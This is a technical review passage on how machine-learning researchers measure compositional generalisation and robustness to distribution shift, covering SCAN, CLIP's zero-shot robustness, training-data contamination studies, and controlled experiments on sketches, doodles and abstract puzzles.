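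Research on people provides a counterargument. Kim and Smolensky taught adults an artificial language in which adjectives described only grammatical objects, and the participants still used adjectives with subjects more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults bring a lifetime of language experience to such a task, while a network trained from scratch has none, which is a good reason not to treat adults and networks as equals. The phrase test can show whether a network shares people's tendency to extend a pattern, but it is a poor measure of the ability to recombine, because a network that restricts phrases to objects has learned a rule that fits its training data perfectly.

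SCAN has produced both a misleading failure and a misleading success. In the original test, networks that saw "jump" only on its own could not handle commands such as "jump twice". *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) kept the test and the single "jump" example, but added more verbs that followed the same rules as "walk", without enlarging the training set. Standard networks then achieved near-perfect accuracy, so the original networks had failed largely because they had only three other verbs to learn from.

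In another experiment, Patel and colleagues kept the original verbs but changed the action for "jump" from JUMP to WALK in both training and testing. A transformer again scored almost perfectly, although "jump" still appeared only once in training. "Jump twice" was a new command, but it now had the same answer as "walk twice", which explains the high score. The low score in the original test reflected poor coverage.

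### Do compositionality benchmarks agree?

If benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compares the rankings of six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets, including SCAN and COGS. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

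The average τ between splits was 0.22, so two splits put a pair of models in the same order only about 61% of the time. Random variation in training explains only some of this disagreement, since repeated runs on the same split had an average τ of 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7, and several of those paired an ordinary random split with a compositional one. In one extreme case, the pretrained models T5 and BART scored 83% and 79% on the COGS generalisation set, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95% and BART scored 0.4%.

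Different ideas of compositionality explain only part of the disagreement. Splits of the same dataset made in different ways had an average τ of 0.38, while splits of different datasets made in the same way averaged 0.32. Tests that all used longer sequences averaged only 0.16 across datasets. Datasets written by people agreed more with each other (0.54) than artificial datasets did (0.22). Word choice also mattered. When Sun and colleagues replaced familiar words with invented ones, scores dropped sharply for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch. The individual τ values are rough because they come from only six kinds of model, but overall agreement is clearly low.

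Two compositionality benchmarks could agree closely without measuring recombination, either because generally stronger models do better on both or because the two use the same answer format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, though none of its categories was compositionality. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often agreed as strongly with those labelled "knowledge" as with each other, perhaps because models that are better overall do well on both. In a subset of the benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted agreement better than sharing a concept.

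## Does a high zero-shot score show robustness to distribution shift?

An unseen combination may be less new than it looks if the training data contain an equivalent one, and the same can happen with robustness tests. Researchers designed the best-known image tests to differ from one training set, ImageNet, and then ran them on models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. These models scored well without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, and many researchers took their zero-shot scores as a sign of robustness. Later experiments showed that much of the success on sketches and paintings depended on having such images in the training data.

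### Changing the pictures and keeping the labels

ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures, nearly all photographs, in 1,000 classes such as "goldfinch" and "toilet paper". Its training set has about 1.28 million images. Evaluators usually test a model's robustness by keeping some or all of these classes and changing the kind of picture. The model has already learned every class in the test, so any drop in accuracy should come from the change in the images.

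The most controlled way to test robustness to distribution shift is to damage existing photos. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as compression artifacts to ImageNet's validation images, at five levels of severity. The object, pose and background stay the same, so evaluators can compare a model's results on clean and damaged copies of the same photo.

ImageNet-V2 makes a much smaller change. It contains new photos gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, yet models still lose accuracy on them. Other tests change the style. ImageNet-R contains renditions of the objects, such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.

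*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) uses shifts that arise when people deploy models. In one dataset, a model learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a second, it has to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in new locations. The list of species stays the same, but some are more common in one place than another, so this test combines new backgrounds with label shift.

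*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares standard ImageNet models with versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and picks the closest match. The table gives results for two models that both use a ResNet-50 image network.

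| Test | Change from ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | CLIP with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | None | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photos, same procedure | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints and positions | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% |
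| ImageNet-A | Photos that are hard for a ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 22.8% |

The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to the standard model because the test's photos were chosen to be hard for ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s to classify. CLIP has a large advantage on the rendition tests even though it is 16 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos.

### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on its shifted versions too. A higher score on ImageNet-Sketch may therefore show only that a model is better at recognising objects in general. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness to separate this general improvement from a smaller sensitivity to the shift. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it in two steps. Researchers first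 use a group of baseline models to predict shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy x:

β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

They then subtract the prediction from what model f actually scored:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and expit is its inverse. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and on this scale the scores of many models lie close to a straight line with slope w and intercept b.

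We can try this on the ImageNet-Sketch results. A line with w = 1.5 and b = −3 passes close to the standard ResNet-50 and to the most accurate standard model in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Real studies fit the line to dozens of models, so these values are only for illustration. For the CLIP model, the calculation is:

1. ImageNet accuracy is 59.9%, and logit(0.599) is about 0.40.
2. The line gives 1.5 × 0.40 − 3 = −2.4.
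3. Since expit(−2.4) is about 0.083, the predicted accuracy on sketches is 8.3%.
4. The actual accuracy is 35.5%, so effective robustness is about 27 percentage points.

The same line predicts 22.1% for the standard ResNet-50, which scored 22.2%. Its effective robustness is therefore about zero, so it loses as much accuracy as we would expect from a standard model of its quality. That loss is still 54 points, so a model with zero effective robustness can fail badly on sketches.

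Positive effective robustness doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models had positive effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but the four they could match with a standard model of the same design were all less accurate than that model. Someone choosing a model to use on new photos would normally care more about accuracy than effective robustness.

### Two claims in one score

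The 2021 CLIP paper reported that zero-shot CLIP reduced the robustness gap by up to 75%. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted tests. The paper plausibly suggested that zero-shot models might be more robust because a model that never trained on ImageNet can't learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet, such as a typical background for a class. It also acknowledged that CLIP's large and varied training data might be responsible.

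CLIP's zero-shot status means only that it did not train on ImageNet's labelled examples. Its score on ImageNet-Sketch shows robustness to an unfamiliar style only if it also saw few sketches in training. That is a reasonable assumption for a model trained on ImageNet, which contains very few sketches, but a doubtful one for CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness to artificial distortions and adversarial attacks (changes designed to make a model fail) was on average 11.8% lower than that of the corresponding ImageNet models. CLIP was especially vulnerable when the researchers wrote the name of a wrong class on the picture. Its lower accuracy on clean photos may explain part of its weakness under distortion, but these results are hard to reconcile with a general gain in robustness.

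### Which test counts as in-distribution?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness, including its training objective, its use of language, the size of its dataset and the kind of images in it. They found that models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness even when their training objectives and architectures differed. They concluded that the training distribution was the main cause, but didn't identify which property of it mattered.

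The formula for effective robustness requires a single in-distribution (ID) test, which is a problem when models have different training data. Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photos, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. Predicting scores from ImageNet accuracy generally made the YFCC models appear more robust, but using a test set drawn from YFCC instead generally reversed the result.

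Suppose a model trained on ImageNet scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, a model trained on YFCC scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC, and both score 55% on the shifted test. If ImageNet is the in-distribution (ID) test, the YFCC model looks more robust, because 55% is high for a model that scored only 50% on ImageNet. If YFCC is the ID test, the ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason. Each model looks robust when the ID test does not match its training data.

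Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two ID tests together, one for each training set. If x and y are a model's accuracies on them, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b)

This replaces the line with a plane. The table shows how much of the apparent gain remained. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes, CIFAR-10.2 is a newer dataset of the same kind, and LAION is an open dataset of captioned web images. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP.

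| Models | Shifted test | Effective robustness, one ID test | Effective robustness, two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 points | 0.56 points |
| 13 trained on YFCC | Average of four ImageNet variants | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| 14 trained on LAION | Average of four ImageNet variants | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| OpenCLIP trained on LAION | ImageNet-R | 39.80 points | 7.49 points |

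The researchers also used the ImageNet, YFCC and LAION models in the table to fit the planes, so these models' remaining gains should be small. The OpenCLIP models are a better check because the researchers did not use them in the fit. Their gain, averaged over the four ImageNet variants, fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points, although a gain of 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

The plane also made much better predictions. For the ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with one ID test to 0.982 with two. However, a test set drawn from LAION presumably includes LAION's usual share of drawings and paintings. Accuracy on it would then partly measure how well models recognise renditions, which is what the plane is supposed to predict. The vanishing gain suggests that LAION models, which may still be good at renditions, score about as well on them as we would expect given how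 well they handle the kind of images they trained on.

The method also requires a test set for each model's training distribution, so evaluators can't apply it directly to models trained on private data. Shi and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the usual shifted tests are still out-of-distribution (OOD) for models trained on web data.

### Removing near-duplicates, then a whole style

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) investigated that question by looking for close matches to the test images. LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION. It correctly classified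 up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate there, compared with 35% of those with no close match.

The researchers then removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. They started with a smaller LAION dataset of about 200 million images, with duplicates already removed, and added ImageNet's training photos. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photo and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photo was. The sketches were then as far from the new training set as from ImageNet.

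The procedure removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for ImageNet models predicted only about 14% for a model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos, so the new model still scored about 30 points higher than expected. The researchers concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

The model in this experiment was no longer zero-shot on ImageNet, because it had trained on ImageNet's photos with captions naming their classes. The researchers found similar trends without those photos, so training on them probably had little effect on the conclusion.

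*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the earlier experiment had addressed only sample contamination, in which the training data contain copies or near-copies of test items. Domain contamination occurs when the training data contain pictures in the same style as the test pictures, even if the pictures themselves are different. Deleting close matches to a test sketch of a dog can leave millions of other sketches in the training data.

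To remove the style itself, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. Pictures with realistic, detailed textures counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. A third group held ambiguous cases, such as collages. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and ran them on the 200-million-image dataset. To keep mistakes rare, they accepted only images that the classifiers labelled with high confidence. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions.

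They then trained identical CLIP models on datasets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on five photo tests and seven rendition tests. The last column uses cleaned versions of the rendition tests, because some of the originals contained a noticeable number of ordinary photos.

| Training data, about 57 million images | Photo tests | Rendition tests | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
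| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62% | 40.66% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 40.78% |

The models trained on LAION-Natural and on the random sample are equally zero-shot, since neither used ImageNet's labelled examples. They are about equally accurate on photos, but the LAION-Natural model, which was trained without renditions, scored almost 19 points lower on the rendition tests. Replacing some of its training photos with renditions restored the lost accuracy, so the gap is unlikely to be due to an unrelated difference, such as the random sample's larger share of ambiguous images.

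The two removal experiments are compatible because they removed different kinds of images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the earlier study's dataset, from which close matches to all six test sets had been removed. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the removal, so the model still had more than 10 million renditions to learn from. CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of a test sketch to recognise it, but its performance drops sharply when it is trained on hardly any renditions.

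The earlier result may therefore include some compositional generalisation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that removing close matches to a dog sketch left sketches of other animals and objects. But it also left some dog sketches, so the procedure can't show whether CLIP combined a familiar class with a familiar style. Kempf and colleagues later controlled the combinations of class and style directly.

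Training on photos alone helped somewhat with renditions. A score of 17.81% is far above chance for hundreds of classes, though LAION-Natural may contain a few renditions. On a separate set of labelled images, about 5% of the pictures that the classifier accepted as natural were something else. Models trained on more photos also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the rendition tests.

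The finding applies only to renditions. On photo tests, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the LAION-Natural models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, so renditions in the training data don't explain CLIP's gains on those tests. The photos in LAION may vary more in viewpoint and setting than those in ImageNet, but the experiment did not separate these factors.

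All the models in the experiment were trained on far fewer images than the original CLIP, which used 400 million. In the cleaned tests, models trained without renditions were typically about 40% as accurate on renditions as models trained on random samples of the same size. This ratio changed little between 4 million and 57 million training images. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect at larger scales, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on CLIP's training data because the company has not released it.

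### How often did the model see the class?

A model's training data can also contain many examples of the classes in a zero-shot test. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) counted how often the concepts in common tests appeared in five image-text training sets. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, including image classifiers like CLIP and models that generate images from text. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

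Suppose each tenfold increase in frequency adds 10 points of accuracy. Going from 100 to 1,000 images of a bird species would then improve accuracy as much as going from 100,000 to 1 million. A model could score well on average because a test mostly contains common objects, and still do badly on rare ones. The trend persisted when the researchers controlled for similarity between training and test examples, so near-duplicates do not fully explain it.

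A rare class can also make a familiar style look difficult. If a model has seen many sketches but only ten pictures of a rare bird, it may fail on a sketch of that bird because of the class rather than the style. An overall zero-shot score doesn't separate the two causes. The frequency result is a correlation, and common concepts may be easier for other reasons, such as more distinctive shapes, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that zero-shot tasks are unfamiliar to the model.

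### Are any image tests still out-of-distribution?

ImageNet-C tests models on corruptions such as blur and compression marks, which are common on the web, so its images are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar images in LAION and designed six stranger distortions for a replacement benchmark, *LAION-C*. One rebuilds the photo as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another turns it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with geometric shapes. The others cover parts of the photo with pieces of other images, imitate digital glitches, or brighten and darken squares in a checkerboard pattern.

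Three kinds of evidence suggest that LAION-C's distortions are more novel than those in ImageNet-C. First, LAION already contains examples of ordinary corruption. Second, models perform much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Third, LAION-C is further from LAION by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the image features of two datasets and is zero when the feature distributions match. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

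Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can be hard just by hiding the object. The researchers checked that the images were still recognisable by training one model directly on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. This shows that the images retain enough information to classify, but not that the distortions are novel, since training can also improve a model's accuracy on difficult images of a familiar kind.

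The distance measure is more relevant, but it compares whole datasets, so it can't rule out that LAION contains individual images like those in LAION-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for example, both exist online. The evidence supports only the claim that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is.

Even so, the results suggest that web-trained models have improved on more than the corruptions common in their training data. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who chose among 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "chair". The best models matched or beat the best participants, and were far ahead on three of the distortions, including the geometric shapes. This is better evidence of robustness to unusual images than a high score on ImageNet-C, because these distortions were probably rare in the models' training data.

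*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It is unrelated to the 2021 paper *OoD-Bench*, which measured diversity and correlation shift. It uses photos from existing datasets of everyday scenes and street traffic, and the task is to identify whether each photo contains a particular object, such as a book or a car. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, each flagged pairs of image and object that they scored low or ranked below a wrong answer. These pairs often involve small background objects or objects with an unusual form. Pairs that both models flagged went into the hard set.

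GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on ordinary pairs to 65.1% on the hard set, and Gemini's from 91.1% to 63.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. Whether the benchmark shows a failure on OOD data matters beyond these two models.

For open models, Lin and colleagues checked their claim against COCO, one of the datasets they used. They selected difficult pairs from COCO's training images by the same rules and examined 50 models trained on COCO. A pair counted as overlapping if any text accompanying the image in a model's training data mentioned the object. They were confident that the overlap was at most 5% for 49 of the models, but at most 2% for only 27.

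This is evidence that the training texts rarely mentioned those objects in those images, but the models may still have trained on images of such objects. Suppose a training photo shows a living room with a small book on a shelf, and its caption mentions only the sofa. The pair "this photo, book" counts as non-overlapping, although the model trained on the photo and probably on many others that show books, including small ones in the background. The 50 models were also far from independent, since several families contributed multiple sizes or versions of the same model.

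The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, so the researchers had to show that their check on the training images carried over. They found that the difficult pairs from the two sets were statistically equivalent. This further weakens the OOD claim, because it means that the benchmark's COCO questions resemble difficult cases from data on which the open models had trained. Selecting those cases changes their frequency, which is a distribution shift in the broad sense, but it doesn't place them outside the training support.

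Lin and colleagues argue that their cases differ from ordinary hard examples. They used an object detector to select a separate set of hard images, and only 206 of the 5,079 difficult COCO pairs appeared in it. Accuracy losses varied between models from about 6 to 33 points on the detector's set and from about 12 to 28 on the OODBench pairs. Weaknesses shared with CLIP may explain the more consistent losses more simply than a shared lack of training data does. CLIP helped to select the questions, and some of the tested models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, use a version of it to process images.

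The evidence for GPT-4o and Gemini is weaker still, because their training data are private. Lin and colleagues infer that the hard pairs are OOD for these models because the models' accuracy fell about as much as that of two open models. A difficult in-distribution test could produce the same drop, so the drop alone doesn't establish whether the training data included similar images. The models did often overlook inconspicuous or unusual objects, which matters for uses such as driving.

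## What happens when both abilities are measured in the same models?

Kempf and colleagues avoided the problem of private training data by assembling their own datasets. They trained versions of CLIP on different mixtures of photos and drawings and tested every version on the same images, so differences in accuracy had to come from training.

### Four training mixtures

Most of the photos and their captions came from ImageNet-Captions. The drawings came from DomainNet, whose 345 classes appear as photos, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The researchers set aside 15 classes, including lion, pizza, saxophone and traffic light. In the sketch test, each model classified sketches of these 15 classes, choosing among all 345 class names. Every mixture included photos of all the classes, so none of the tested classes was new to the models.

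The table shows the four mixtures, followed by a reference mixture that also contains the tested combinations. Accuracy is the average of three training runs.

| Training data | Sketches in training | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | None | 19.5% |
| Photos and four other styles | None | 30.1% |
| Photos and some sketches | The other 330 classes | 19.2% |
| Photos, four other styles and some sketches | The other 330 classes | 28.1% |
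| Photos, four other styles and all sketches | All 345 classes | 44.3% |

Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles to the training photos raised accuracy on sketches by almost 11 points. This is domain generalisation, because the model had still not trained on DomainNet's sketches. When training included some sketches, adding the same four styles raised accuracy from 19.2% to 28.1%. Clipart and paintings contributed most of that gain, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy.

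Kempf and colleagues gradually added sketches of the 15 classes and found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added. The model reached its best score only when they had added all the sketches, so a handful of examples did not close the gap with the reference mixture.

### Why did other sketches not help?

A model trained on sketches of 330 classes scored 28.1% at recognising sketches of other classes, such as lions, while a model trained without any sketches scored 30.1%. We might expect the first model to do better, because it had seen how sketches differ from photos. Kempf and colleagues conclude that compositional generalisation can be weaker than domain generalisation.

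The evidence that the extra sketches did not help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. The scores varied by about a point between runs, and the order changed with the style. The next table gives the same comparison for each of the five styles, using the mixtures that include the other four.

| Test style | No images in this style | Images of the other 330 classes | Images of all 345 classes |
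|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Doodles | 4.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |
| Sketches | 30.1% | 28.1% | 44.3% |

The researchers also repeated the clipart and sketch tests with other image encoders, other photo collections and a different training objective. Including their standard set-up, this gave 12 comparisons, and partial exposure to the test style produced better results in seven. These seven included both comparisons that used photos from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. Kempf and colleagues attribute the CC12M results to domain contamination, since that collection already contains many sketches and clipart images.

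They suspected that a shortcut explained the missing benefit. If all the sketches in training belong to 330 classes, a model can learn that every sketch belongs to one of them. It might then label a sketch of a lion "tiger", because it has trained on sketches of tigers but not of lions.

To test this, they replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches of ImageNet classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but a preference for familiar sketch classes could no longer cause wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, well above the 30.1% for the model trained without sketches. Sketches of other objects therefore helped, closing about half of the gap between training on no sketches and training on all of them.

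The replacement sketches came from a different collection and covered different classes, which could explain some of the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers kept the new sketches in training throughout and gradually removed the sketches of the competing classes. With two exceptions, accuracy rose fairly steadily, and this rise makes the shortcut explanation more convincing.

This is the same preference for familiar answers that evaluators try to correct with a calibration bias in compositional zero-shot tests. The sketches of the 330 classes seem to have made the model better at sketches but also biased it against the right label, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The problem was clearer in ordinary classifiers, whose accuracy was 27.4% without sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the competing classes and 30.1% with sketches of classes that were not possible answers.

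A developer who knows which labels a model will choose between could select training images to avoid the shortcut. This is harder with a model like CLIP, because users supply the labels after training.

### Shared features and the failure on doodles

Training on more styles also changed the models' internal features. Kempf and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret, and compared the most important features for the same class in different styles. In models trained on many styles, the overlap was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for sketches and about 7 points higher for clipart than in models trained mainly on photos. The comparison used models trained on CC12M because the method extracted poor features from those trained on ImageNet-Captions.

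Doodles are a useful test of whether such sharing matters. A model trained on doodles of the 330 classes, along with the other styles, recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of those from the 15 held-out classes. Its ability to recognise doodles did not carry over to new objects.

The captions were one possible cause. Half of them named the style, for example as "doodle", which might have taught the model to keep doodles apart from other pictures. When the researchers retrained the model with neutral terms such as "image", doodles lay closer to other pictures of the same class in the network's final layer, but accuracy on the held-out classes was still only 0.7%.

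The difference remained in the earlier layers. For the same class, doodles shared fewer important neurons with the other styles. The circuits, meaning the important neurons and their strongest connections, were also less similar, scoring 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles on a scale from 0 to 1. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model needs to share intermediate features and circuits to generalise. They did not directly increase the sharing and test whether accuracy rose, so their results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

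### New values to name and new values to ignore

A completely new style can be no harder than a new combination, which may seem odd given two other results. Values absent from training were the hardest case on the difficulty ladder from Camposampiero and colleagues. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) found a similar order with visual puzzles. Its best model did worst when attribute values lay outside the training range, and better when familiar attributes appeared in new pairs.

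The results are compatible because the new value has a different role in each task. On the difficulty ladder, the model has to name the new value, such as answering "large" when training contained no large objects. In the puzzles, it has to use the new value to work out the pattern. In the sketch test, it should ignore the new value, because the style of a picture doesn't change whether it shows a lion.

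Schott and colleagues observed both outcomes in the same networks. When one factor took a value outside the training range, the networks tended to predict a value inside it. Their predictions for the other factors stayed fairly accurate, as long as only one factor was out of range. For example, a network trained on small and medium hearts may well call a large heart medium-sized but identify its shape correctly. An evaluator would then report either a failure to extrapolate or robustness to a change in size, depending on whether they scored size or shape.

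A new value can still cause errors when the model should ignore it. The doodles contained enough information for a model trained on all of them to reach 51.5%, but a model trained without any scored 4.8%. In other cases the new value hides information the model needs. *GenVP* (2025), a paper on generating and solving visual puzzles, found that its model handled sizes between those in training but did poorly with sizes outside that range. The researchers attribute this to some new objects being too small for the network to extract their features easily.

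New combinations also vary in difficulty. Camposampiero and colleagues found that almost no architecture handled new pairings of shape and size well on every dataset that included them, whatever the training method. They suggest that this pair may be intrinsically harder because the two factors interact. Ranking "new style" against "new combination" by difficulty is therefore not very meaningful unless the ranking specifies the factors involved and what the model has to report.

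### Do methods that help with one shift help with others?

Kempf and colleagues found that the same data could help with one kind of test and not another. By contrast, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found that a method that improved accuracy under one shift tended to do so under others, even if it was designed for only one. The study evaluated 26 algorithms using more than 100,000 models.

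Most of the experiments used five datasets with labelled attributes. One attribute, such as an object's shape, was the answer, and the researchers manipulated three others, such as its colour, its size and the background. They created three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** each shape nearly always appears in its own colour during training.
- **Low data drift:** some values, such as red, are rare in training.
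- **Unseen data shift:** some values, such as blue, are missing from training.

They also applied two or three of these at once to different attributes. In the test set, all combinations were equally common.

Spurious correlation was the hardest shift, and combining it with other shifts made almost no further difference. Simple methods gave the most reliable improvements. ResNet-18 averaged 62.4% across the shifts when trained from scratch. Random alterations to the training images raised this to 71.5%, and pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 81.5%. Group DRO, also trained from scratch, reached only 63.3%.

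The results may have been consistent across shifts partly because some models were better in general. Altering the training images also improved accuracy when there was no shift, a gain that measures of effective robustness are meant to remove. The consistency also differs from what Ye and colleagues found, which was that specialised algorithms mostly helped with at most one of two kinds of shift, possibly because image alterations and pretraining are less specialised than most of those algorithms.

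It is harder to say whether this study tested recombination. An unseen data shift introduces a new value for the model to ignore, so it resembles the test with no sketches in training. Low data drift makes some values rare but doesn't deliberately remove any combination. Under the definition of spurious correlation, most pairings of shape and colour would be missing from training, but the researchers made 1% of the training images counterexamples, such as a square in the "wrong" colour.

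On Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured objects in a room, the standard training set for this shift had only 65 images, so 1% counterexamples meant about one image. With four shapes and four colours, 12 of the 16 pairings break the correlation, and at least 11 of these would have had no training image. Yet these 12 pairings made up three-quarters of the test. dSprites had about 11 counterexamples for six such pairings, so most of the pairings probably appeared in training at least once.

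Some of the tests therefore contained many unseen combinations of a class and a nuisance factor. But the study did not report results on these combinations separately from results on familiar ones, and its models never had to name two factors or apply two operations. Its results are good evidence that general improvements carry over between shifts in nuisance factors, but they do not show that these improvements help a model combine parts that both affect the answer.

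### Compositional feature alignment

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a training method for the missing cells in a grid of classes and styles. The method, compositional feature alignment, tries to give a pretrained image model separate features for class and style. It has two stages:

1. Keep the image encoder fixed and train two simple classifiers on its features, one for class and one for style. A constraint makes the two classifiers use perpendicular directions, so that a change along a style direction leaves the class scores alone.
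2. Freeze both classifiers and fine-tune the encoder to fit them.

Under idealised assumptions, each training image's features are then the sum of a class part and a style part, like the numbers in the earlier additive grid. The researchers acknowledge that images from missing cells may not follow this structure, even if all the training images do.

They tested the method on CG-Bench, a benchmark they built from four existing datasets: Office-Home, DomainNet, wildlife photos and satellite images. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on familiar and unseen pairings in two of the datasets.

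| Method | Office-Home, familiar | Office-Home, unseen | DomainNet, familiar | DomainNet, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89.2% | 50.3% | 61.7% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.3% | 51.0% | 82.0% | 7.5% |
| Compositional feature alignment | 94.3% | 54.3% | 81.6% | 7.3% |
| Compositional feature alignment, averaged with the original model | 93.1% | 56.9% | 76.5% | 9.2% |

The method helped on Office-Home but made little difference on DomainNet. Its gains with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, were also small, at 0.6 points on Office-Home before averaging. The method needed few style labels. With labels for only 10% of the Office-Home images, accuracy with CLIP on unseen pairings was 53.4%.

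Most of the gap between 82.0% and 7.5% on DomainNet comes from how the researchers chose which cells to withhold, not from a failure to recombine class and style. They withheld the 20% on which CLIP had the lowest accuracy before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those cells was already 55 points lower, so their absence from training can't explain the whole 75-point gap afterwards.

The change produced by fine-tuning is more informative. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 20 points on familiar pairings but by less than one point on unseen ones, so the model applied very little of what it learned to the unseen pairings. This comparison is still imperfect, because hard pairings may improve slowly even when they are included in training. To measure the effect of leaving pairings out, we would also need a model trained with them included, which the reference mixture provides in the sketch experiment.

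### Changing the operations or the surroundings

The clearest later comparison uses abstract puzzles instead of photos. In *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025), a network receives a grid of coloured shapes and must draw the result of applying a sequence of operations, such as moving or rotating each shape. The researchers trained four kinds of small network from scratch and varied either the sequence of operations or the surroundings. An answer counted as correct only if every square was right. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four networks.

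| Change in the test | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of familiar operations | 16.5–81.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Three operations, after training on one or two | 29.4–84.1% | 4.0–8.3% |
| Three or four objects, after training on one or two | 93.8–99.5% | 78.9–90.1% |
| Larger grids | 82.0–98.5% | 2.1–77.0% |
| Larger objects | 57.6–92.0% | 22.5–27.2% |
| Asymmetric, multicoloured objects | 46.2–86.9% | 19.0–37.5% |
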